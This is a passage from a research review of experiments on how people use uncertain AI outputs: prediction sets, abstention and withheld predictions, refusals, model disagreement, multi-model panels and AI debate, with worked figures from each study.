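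Cresswell and colleagues' main experiment does not show whether the sets helped by warning people about hard cases or by narrowing their options, because the sets varied in length and were also shorter on average than the fixed lists. A follow-up with new participants suggests that narrowing helped. When the researchers used a less efficient method that raised the average length of the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People did about equally well with both methods on sets of the same length, and the loss came from having fewer sets with only one answer. People working alone also did worse on the cases for which the model gave longer sets, so a long set may often have signaled a difficulty that people had already noticed.

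A longer range or set can still warn people that the model is unsure. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, people relied less on the AI when its range was wider, although a price range doesn't remove options from a list. To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of removing options in prediction sets, an experiment could show two groups the same three answers and tell only one group how unsure the model was. It could tell a third group that the model had narrowed the case to two answers, but not which two.

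If prediction sets help by narrowing the options, the model needs to produce shorter lists without losing coverage, which generally requires a more accurate model. If they help by warning people that the model is unsure, a label saying so might work as well as a list and be quicker to read.

### Equal coverage, unequal help

If people benefit mainly from short lists, those lists may help with some groups of cases more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in three randomised experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. For each group of cases, they measured how much more accurate people with prediction sets were than people without AI, and found that the gains differed between groups.

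Giving every group the same coverage, a common proposal for making prediction sets fair, made the gap between groups larger. Suppose a model reads scans from older patients less accurately than scans from younger ones. A single cut-off is likely to make coverage too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. To equalize coverage, the hospital has to lengthen the lists for older patients and shorten them for younger ones, so doctors get more help with the patients whose scans the model already reads well. The researchers recommend equalizing the average list length instead, which was associated with smaller gaps in their experiments. But older patients' lists would then omit the right diagnosis more often, which is a serious drawback if doctors rarely look beyond the list.

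### One scan, three displays

The earlier lung scan example shows how the displays differ in use. The model gives a 55% probability of cancer, 21% of tuberculosis, 17% of an old scar and 7% of pneumonia. A biopsy does 3 units of harm, and waiting does 10 if the patient has cancer, so a biopsy is better when the chance of cancer is above 30%. The model could also give a range for the chance of cancer.

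| What the screen shows | What it supports | What it may lead the doctor to miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancer, 55%" | A biopsy, because 55% is above 30% | Tuberculosis, which the screen does not mention |
| "Cancer, tuberculosis or an old scar" (90% coverage) | A test that tells the three apart, such as a sputum test for tuberculosis | That cancer is more than twice as likely as either alternative, and that pneumonia is possible |
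| "Chance of cancer: 40–70%" | A biopsy, because the whole range is above 30% | The other diagnoses, and what the width of the range means |

If the range were 20–60%, it would include the threshold, and the doctor would have a reason to get more information before deciding. The single score would not show this. But a doctor might think a wide range meant a more serious illness, much as people thought the widening cone meant a growing storm. Marusich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from showing a spread instead of a single estimate, but their participants could not ask for more information.

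Unlike the score, the list alerts the doctor to tuberculosis, but it does not show which action is best, a limitation that Hullman and colleagues point out for sets in general. Putting a probability beside each listed diagnosis would show the doctor both what the possibilities are and how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues' top-ten display came close to this, but it always had ten entries, and its scores became unreliable on corrupted images.

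## Experiments on abstention

The theoretical gains from abstention depend on people deciding the cases they are handed as they would without any AI. Whether they do may depend on how the system abstains. Suppose a model has no reliable answer for a lung scan:

- In announced abstention, the screen states that there is no recommendation, so the doctor knows that a model has processed the scan without giving an answer.
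- In silent abstention, the screen shows nothing unusual, and the doctor may not know that a model was involved.
- In a refusal on safety grounds, the system withholds an answer because it could do harm, for example when a patient asks a chatbot how much of a dangerous drug to take. Such a refusal gives no information about whether the answer would have been right.

Nearly all the experiments on decisions concern announced abstention.

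### Photographs with and without a notice

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Conservationists need to find the photographs with animals, but about seven in ten are empty because wind or heat can set off a camera. A group of models scored each photograph for the presence of an animal. The system deferred to a person whenever the score fell within a range where people had previously been more reliable than the models. It deferred on about 1% of photographs, which would reduce human work from about 300 hours a month to at most 3.

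For the experiment, the researchers took 80 photographs on which the system had deferred, half of which the models had classified correctly. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether each one contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

| Message | Example | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral only | "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| Deferral and prediction | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | about 59% |
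| No message | – | 58.4% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present" | about 56% |

The two approximate figures are derived from averages that Bondi and colleagues published for pairs of messages. The notice of deferral alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message, a significant difference. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but this is a guess because they did not record how long people looked.

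Adding the model's prediction did harm. Compared with no message, a prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the photographs that the models had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those they had misclassified. The loss was larger because people and the models tended to fail on the same photographs. Without a message, people's answers matched about 70% of the correct predictions but only 45% of the wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change more of their answers.

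These figures also show how accurate a prediction has to be before it is worth displaying. If the models are right on a share q of the photographs, a prediction changes people's accuracy by

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q) points,

which is above 0 only if q is above about 63%. The models were right on 50% of the photographs in the experiment and on 58% of all those on which the system deferred, so it was better to hide the predictions. The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to predictions that were right more often.

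### Is a silent handover neutral?

The photographs without a message come closest to silent abstention, but they are an imperfect test of it because participants knew about the AI and had seen deferral notices on other photographs. They may have taken a missing notice to mean that the system had no doubts, and looked less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point advantage could therefore come from worse decisions on the photographs without a message. A separate group who had never heard of the AI would have shown how people decide without it.

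*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI delegated some of the work to people. Delegation improved performance and satisfaction whether or not people knew about it, which suggests that people can benefit from a handover without being told about it. However, the benefit may come mainly from giving people cases that suit them, which would not show whether they decide each case as they would have alone.

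### Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians

A medical system often makes several predictions about one patient and may withhold only some of them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, or serious shortness of breath. The condition has three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three or none, so clinicians made three decisions per case. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true diagnoses.

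The experiment had three steps:

1. Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
2. The researchers introduced an AI that scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that withheld some of them.
3. Each clinician treated six more patients. For three of these, the AI had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. One group saw that prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in its place.

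The researchers marked 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and nearly all of those 28 were wrong. The table shows how clinicians decided on the conditions in the marked predictions. A needless treatment is one for a condition the patient did not have, and a missed treatment is a failure to treat a condition the patient did have. Each rate is a share of the decisions in which that error was possible.

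| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions clearly harmed the clinicians' decisions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% without AI. Needless treatments returned to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed significantly above theirs, by 11 percentage points. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one in acute respiratory failure.

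The estimates are rough. The researchers compared each AI condition with no AI but did not report a test of the difference between 50% and 55%. They also estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the rows are not fully consistent. For example, error rates of 41% and 42% would imply an accuracy of about 58%, not 55%.

### Why clinicians might miss more treatments

One of the two explanations Jabbour and colleagues propose is that clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. The researchers tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm, before they could continue, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but clinicians may have forgotten this several patients later.

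The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician may think mostly about heart failure.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding all three predictions. If clinicians miss treatments because they misread the message, they should still miss them. If visible scores draw their attention away from other conditions, the problem should disappear, because no scores would be shown. In the photograph experiment, withholding the only prediction also left none visible, and the notice raised accuracy. But Bondi and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether people missed more animals.

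The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld predictions, but they did no better than they did without AI. They should have done better if seeing a case as hard makes people concentrate more, as Bondi and colleagues suggest.

### How far the clinical result can be trusted

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or a change of routine could have affected only the cases with AI. This is a serious alternative explanation for the rise in missed treatments, because the rise was almost the same whether the AI showed its wrong predictions or withheld them. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown how much of the rise came from the order of the cases.

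The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups does not have this problem. In it, withholding wrong predictions reduced needless treatments by 14 points and made almost no difference to missed treatments. The evidence that wrong predictions lead to needless treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that abstention leads to missed treatment.

The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. This let them study the clinicians' reactions separately from how well the system selects predictions to withhold. A system in a hospital wouldn't have the true diagnoses and would have to rely on something like its own confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

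Experience with decision support tools may affect how well clinicians do when predictions are withheld. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool at work, accuracy was 61% both without AI and with predictions withheld, and missed treatments rose by only 2 points. Among the other 181, accuracy fell from 64% to 55% and missed treatments rose by 13 points. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not test them for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the survey question did not specify that the tool must use AI.

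### What a wrong suggestion costs

To decide when a system should abstain, a designer needs to know how much people gain from a right suggestion and lose from a wrong one. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, measured both with an easy task. They asked 108 people to judge whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. For 20 clear phrases, everyone saw a correct suggestion from a simulated system. For 10 ambiguous ones, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", the suggestion depended on the group:

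| Suggestion for ambiguous phrases | People's accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| Always right | 76% |
| None, with a notice | 69% |
| Always wrong | 42% |

Compared with abstention, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points, while right ones raised it by only 7, which was not a significant gain. If suggestions are right a share q of the time, and people react to each one as these groups did, they do better than abstention only if

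76q + 42(1 − q) > 69,

or q is above about 79%. This threshold works like the one in Chow's rule for when a model should abstain, but here the losses come from how people actually responded. It is only an illustration, because no participant saw a mixture of right and wrong suggestions on the ambiguous phrases.

People are also poor judges of how much suggestions affect them. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced their answers. Asking users whether they can ignore doubtful advice is therefore a bad way to decide whether to show it. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether people handle a case the same way when told that the AI has abstained as when they work without AI.

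### Effects on later advice

Abstention on one case may also change how people treat advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. They never learned which options were good.

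One group had an AI that, according to the instructions, gave advice when its input would be beneficial. In fact, it showed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, everyone received sound advice to choose something other than their first choice. The researchers counted how often people took it:

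| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the participants who rated their own financial skill highest on a questionnaire. The 5.3-point drop among the others was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Experts made up about a quarter of the participants, so the two effects almost exactly cancel out in the overall average. A company that tested abstention on a mixed group of users could easily conclude that it made no difference. The accuracy of people's first answers did not predict how they reacted, so the difference came from how skilled they believed they were.

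The percentages compare separate groups, so they do not show that abstention made experts more receptive than they were at the start. A further analysis covered cases in which experts had first chosen a bad option. Before any abstention, both groups took advice about equally often (61% with the abstaining AI and 57% with the AI that always gave advice). Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%. Most of the difference therefore came from a decline among experts who always received advice, although that decline was not quite significant on its own (p = 0.08).

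Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental burden. People who trust their own judgment tire of weighing each piece of advice against it, and abstention gives them less to weigh. In a related problem, hospital staff begin to ignore frequent alerts. People with less confidence may see a missing recommendation as lost help, since they still have to make the decision. On a five-point scale, experts reported a burden of 2.1 with the abstaining AI and 2.6 with the other. Other participants reported 2.8 with both.

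In the statistical analysis, lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 points of the experts' 15-point difference. Participants rated the burden after making all eight decisions, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier.

Another possible cause is the advice the comparison group received. On the two decisions where the other group's AI abstained, this group's AI recommended one of the two good options, even to people who had already chosen the other. These pointless objections may have made experts less receptive to later advice. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with so few experts they could have missed one.

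Accepting more advice was harmless in this experiment because the AI's advice was always sound. If the AI made mistakes, the same increase could lead experts to accept more bad advice. Although the experiment shows how abstention affects trust in later advice, it leaves open whether abstaining itself affects people's decisions, because it had no group without AI and did not focus on how well people handled the decisions on which the AI abstained.

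Because the abstentions were random, the experiment also did not test the main purpose of such systems, which is to withhold the advice least likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested a system that learned when advice would probably improve a person's decision and advised people only then. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with constant advice, and responded more positively to the advice they received. The result does not show how much of the improvement came from better-chosen advice and how much from any change in attitude.

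### An AI that always has an answer

People can abstain too, as when an unsure doctor orders another test or refers the patient to a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how people's willingness to abstain changes when an AI always offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

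In some groups, money was at stake. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The last two columns show how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Recorded, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
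| 2 | Recorded, on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Recorded, automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Recorded, automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answers in place of right ones they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

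In the third experiment, putting money at stake made people more careful, but not careful enough to avoid losses. They asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. The published rates imply that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions and people without it lost about 3 cents, whereas declining every question would have avoided any loss.

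Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not delegating sensibly, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know that it was. Someone used to chatbots that usually get facts right had some reason to expect a right answer, and nobody learned during the task how bad this one was. The experiments show how harmful that expectation can be, but not that people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if they knew the AI was unreliable. The questions are also hard mainly for weaker models. GPT-5.5 and two other leading models often answered most of them correctly and failed only on the hardest.

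The results strengthen the case for AI systems that abstain, because an AI that always answers can discourage people from abstaining. But the AI in these experiments was designed to always answer, so the results do not show whether people would say "I don't know" more often after an AI had said it first.

### Reactions to "I am unable to answer"

People may dislike a system that abstains, even if abstaining prevents errors. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 people read an AI's replies to 18 general questions. Depending on the group, the AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, replying "I am unable to answer that question." Some groups also saw a reason, such as a lack of relevant information. Of the remaining replies, half were true and half were invented.

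People rated the invented answers as less accurate than the true ones but preferred invented answers to refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. Giving a reason may therefore make occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones.

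People were dissatisfied with single refusals, but all five groups gave the whole system similar ratings. Papenmeier and colleagues likewise found that people thought an abstaining system was as competent and trustworthy as one that always made suggestions. In the newer experiment, however, people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the AI that never refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from invented ones.

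An AI that declines doubtful questions should be more reliable on the ones it answers, and users who do not notice this might reject good answers. Nahar and colleagues found that people did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the AI sometimes refused. They were right not to, because half of those answers were invented in every group. It is still unknown whether people would notice a real improvement. It is also unknown whether they would make better decisions, because this experiment measured only ratings.

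Research on safety refusals has the same gap. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, it has measured how people perceive these refusals, not what they decide afterwards. For example, Nahar and colleagues cite work by Wester and colleagues, who found that brief, unexplained refusals were especially frustrating, and by Zheng and colleagues, who found that people preferred a full answer to any refusal. If a chatbot refuses to tell a patient what dose to take, the patient might ask a pharmacist, guess, or find a worse answer elsewhere, and that choice determines whether the refusal prevents harm.

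## Experiments on showing disagreement

A system can show that its models disagree and let the decision-maker choose between them, instead of withholding a doubtful answer. Disagreement alone does not identify which model is wrong, so showing it helps only if people can work out which model to trust or if it leads them to look for more evidence.

### A second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the same AI's answers, 15 of which were right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups also saw a second opinion on each review from another crowd worker. These opinions matched the AI's answers on 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

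Second opinions made people follow the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and accuracy did not change significantly. Lu and colleagues also estimated how people reacted to each review. The table converts their estimates for the 77% group into the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review:

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
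|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 87% | 79% |
| AI's answer and a second opinion that agreed | 83% | 71% |
| AI's answer and a second opinion that disagreed | 67% | 55% |

A disagreeing opinion reduced reliance on the AI by 20 points when the AI was right and by 24 when it was wrong, so it did little to help people tell when the AI was right. An agreeing opinion did not increase reliance. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the opinions to judge roughly how good the AI was in general, without working out who was right about each review.

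Overall, the opinions in the 77% group reduced overreliance by about 12 points and raised underreliance by about 6. If an AI is right a share q of the time, reactions of this size change people's accuracy by

12(1 − q) − 6q points,

which is above 0 only if q is below two-thirds. A second opinion of this kind would help people who use a poor AI and slightly harm those who use a good one.

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same opinions but labelled them for some participants as coming from another AI. The label made no significant difference. But the opinions were human judgments, and a real second model might share more of the first model's errors.

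In the third experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and just over a third of those with this option ever used it. Where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the 31 people who asked for them followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They did not reject significantly more of its right answers. This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments but also the weakest evidence, because the group was small and its members had chosen to ask.

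### Panels of three and five models

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested larger panels with 348 online workers. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three things: incomes, reoffending, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They answered, read the predictions and explanations of one, three or five models, and answered again. The models came from a Rashomon set, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so larger panels did not contain more accurate models.

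Using three models instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes and median accuracy from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of models made no significant difference for reoffending, and five models were not significantly better than one on any of the three tasks.

A majority vote should benefit from more models. If their errors were independent, a vote of three models with 70% accuracy would be right 78% of the time, and a vote of five would be right 84% of the time. The errors of these models probably overlapped, because all of them learned from the same 500 cases, so the real gains would be smaller. But the way people handled split panels also limited what they gained. The table shows what they did in the income task when the majority contradicted their first answer:

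| Models for and against the majority answer | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 20% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 51% |
| 3–2 | 31% | 68% |

On a yes-or-no question, if most models contradict a person, any model that disagrees with the majority must agree with that person. When one of three models agreed with them, people kept a right answer almost three times as often as when all three contradicted them. The same pattern was weaker in the other two tasks. The drawback was that people also accepted fewer right answers from the majority when one model disagreed.

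With a 4–1 split, people's final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. With a 3–2 split, accuracy did not improve significantly on any of them, and confidence fell on two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. Another possible reason is that a majority of one is weak evidence, so people had less to gain from it.

Unanimous panels were also right more often than divided ones, so people had good reason to follow them more. This experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing agreement from the effect of receiving better advice.

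### Conformity or sensible counting?

Following a unanimous panel can look like conformity. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people judged something they could plainly see after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in 37% of trials on average. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which comes from believing the others know better, from normative conformity, which comes from not wanting to stand out.

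Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants said they felt pressure from repeated similar opinions, while others said they had treated the models as a majority vote. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, switched to its answer more often. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

If social pressure were the main cause, making the models seem more human should strengthen it. In a further test, 88 people saw panels of three models with faces, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the plain panels. It seems more likely that people took the models' agreement as evidence, which is reasonable when the models' errors are largely independent but risky otherwise.

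### Agreement that means nothing

In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, half of the participants saw only the AI's overall answer, and the other half also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The overall answer was right on 75% of the cars whether the two assessments matched or differed, so a match did not indicate better advice.

| Assessments | What people did | Overall answer only | With both assessments |
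|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Matched | Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflicted | Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments matched, they followed more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Because most of the advice was right, this raised their accuracy on those cars by 3.8 percentage points, to about 66%. They would still have done better by always following the AI. Seeing that the assessments conflicted had almost no effect.

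Lu and colleagues found the reverse. A disagreeing second opinion changed people's behaviour, but an agreeing one did not make them follow the AI more. Differences in what people were shown may explain the conflicting results. In the film-review experiment, the second opinion contradicted the AI's answer and left people to choose. In the car-price experiment, the AI gave an overall answer alongside the conflicting assessments, so people may have assumed that the AI had already resolved the conflict.

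Participants lost nothing by ignoring the conflict, because it did not predict errors in this experiment. They could not have known this, since nobody told them how often the AI was right or what a conflict meant. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would use a conflict that did predict errors.

Both assessments also came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they could easily share a mistake. People may not discount agreement between them even if the system explains that they share a model. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif and colleagues in which people treated sources that relied on each other as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

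Mishra and colleagues make three proposals for designers, none of which they tested:

- Show the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement cannot give false reassurance.
- State what a conflict means for the system's reliability.
- Explain the conflict itself, instead of presenting a separate case for each assessment.

The first proposal may stop working once users learn the rule, because they would then know that the two assessments match whenever the screen doesn't show them separately. The second is useful only if conflicts predict errors, which designers can check on past cases. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases when its assessments match and on 30% when they conflict, the screen can show those figures.

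### Experienced players with two AIs

People may handle disagreement better once they know the models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 24 trivia matches between teams of experienced players. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking a correct AI answer when there was one.

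When a team was wrong and both AIs gave the same right answer, the team switched 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, the rate fell to 45%, even if one of them was right. Teams did worst when one AI repeated their mistake and the other gave the right answer, which they failed to adopt 64.5% of the time. An AI that agrees with a team can therefore lead it to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

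Practice seems to have helped teams choose between the two AIs when they disagreed. Over the tournament, the share of these cases in which teams picked the right AI rose from 27% to 75%. The confidence scores helped little. They came from systems built by different people and were not on a common scale. When teams said they were deciding by these scores, they were right only 52% of the time.

Gor and colleagues did not randomly assign what teams saw, so these rates partly reflect the questions. The AIs probably agreed more often on easier ones. When teams said they had followed agreement between the AIs, they were always right. But trivia questions have many possible wrong answers, so two AIs are less likely to give the same one by accident than on a yes-or-no question. A doctor choosing between "cancer" and "no cancer" should not expect agreement to be as reliable.

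### Letting the models argue

People who see only how a vote split can weigh only the number of votes on each side. In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Because researchers assign the debaters opposite sides, the disagreement itself is not evidence, and any benefit has to come from the arguments.

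In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources and answering questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

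Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The main difference was how often people gave up right answers. People with mainstream views did so in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. Sceptical people also did somewhat better with debate than with the single adviser, but the difference was not significant.

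The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was so often wrong. The published counts imply that people finished with 84% accuracy when that adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If it argued for the truth a share q of the time, and people reacted in the same way, it would lead to better decisions than debate when

84q + 37(1 − q) > 70,

or when q is above about 70%. Debate therefore protects people from a persuasive adviser that is often wrong, but Rahman and colleagues did not show that it beats a good adviser.

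A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each participant judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single one-sided adviser produced no gain. However, participants had only two options, so guessing would have given about 50%. Because they started below that, a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would also have raised their accuracy on average. The percentages suggest that the debate group had about 90 people, too few to distinguish 57.6% clearly from 50%.

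According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. This suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge new evidence.

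### Averaging or choosing

When human advisers disagree, people usually try to pick the best opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba cite the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), who found that this rarely beats averaging the opinions.

Suppose two models estimate the width of a shadow that is really 10 millimetres wide:

| Estimates | Error of the average | Error of the better estimate | Expected error of a random pick |
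|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 13 mm | 0.5 mm | 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 12 and 14 mm | 3 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm |

If the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel, and here even a doctor who always picked the better model would be less accurate than the average of the two. If both estimates are too high or both are too low, the average is more accurate than the worse estimate but less accurate than the better one. Averaging is never worse than picking at random, so choosing is better than averaging only if the doctor can identify the better estimate often enough.

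Majority voting plays a similar role for questions with separate options. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The researchers applied this procedure to more than 41,000 existing decisions in 10 datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. In all 10 datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

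The gain came from how the two methods settle disagreements:

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice was right | Second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person, who had no first answer to defend, agreed with the AI much more often. Across all cases, this gained about 8 points when the AI was right and lost about 4 when it was wrong. The method would do worse with an AI that was wrong more often.

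The comparison is not quite fair, because the procedure uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Giving the AI-advised group a second person too might have narrowed the gap. Berger and colleagues also combined decisions that people had already made, so nobody worked under the procedure itself. A doctor who knew that a colleague would settle any conflict might read scans less carefully. The procedure also needs people with some skill at the task. When people alone were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, the procedure did worse than showing them AI advice with some kinds of explanation.

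### When to show the split

Based on these results, a disagreement is worth showing if the person can resolve it better than a fixed rule can, or can act on it in some other way.

In the earlier example of two lung models with partly shared errors, model 2 is right on 75% of the scans where the models disagree. If doctors are right on 85% of those scans without AI, the hospital should let them decide. If they are right on only 65%, it would do better to show them model 2's answer alone. As with a confidence score, the hospital can check which is the case before it designs the display.

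A doctor who can order another test has a further reason to see the models' disagreement, because a test is most likely to change the decision when the models disagree about a scan. A buyer who has to accept or reject a price on the spot cannot use the disagreement this way and is usually better off with a combined answer, especially when the vote is close and the buyer knows nothing that the models do not.

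A combined answer can still show uncertainty. Instead of "three of five models predict cancer", the screen could show "cancer; right on 60% of past scans with a vote this close". This turns the vote into a confidence score, with the usual strengths and weaknesses of such scores. It also helps when the vote is unanimous, because "all five models agree" may suggest too much certainty. If the models share many errors, they might be right on only 85% of the scans they agree on, and showing that figure would be more useful than reporting the agreement.

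### What an explanation of the conflict would need

In the car-price experiment, some participants also saw explanations, but each explanation covered only one assessment. The one for the photographs discussed the car's condition, and the one for the specifications discussed details such as age and mileage. Across all displays, explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%, mainly because people followed more of the AI's right advice. They did not make people significantly better or worse at rejecting wrong advice.

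Adding a separate explanation for each side could even do harm. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and colleagues in which adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase overreliance. An explanation of the conflict would have to address why the models reached different answers, for example:

"Model A classifies the shadow as cancer because its edge is uneven. Model B classifies it as a scar because it has not grown since last year's scan, which Model A did not have."

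This message identifies the evidence the answers depend on and shows that one model had information the other lacked. It also gives the doctor a claim to check, that the shadow is unchanged. If the hospital has the data, the message could also include how often each model has been right in similar conflicts. Without that record, a doctor may simply side with the model with the more fluent explanation.

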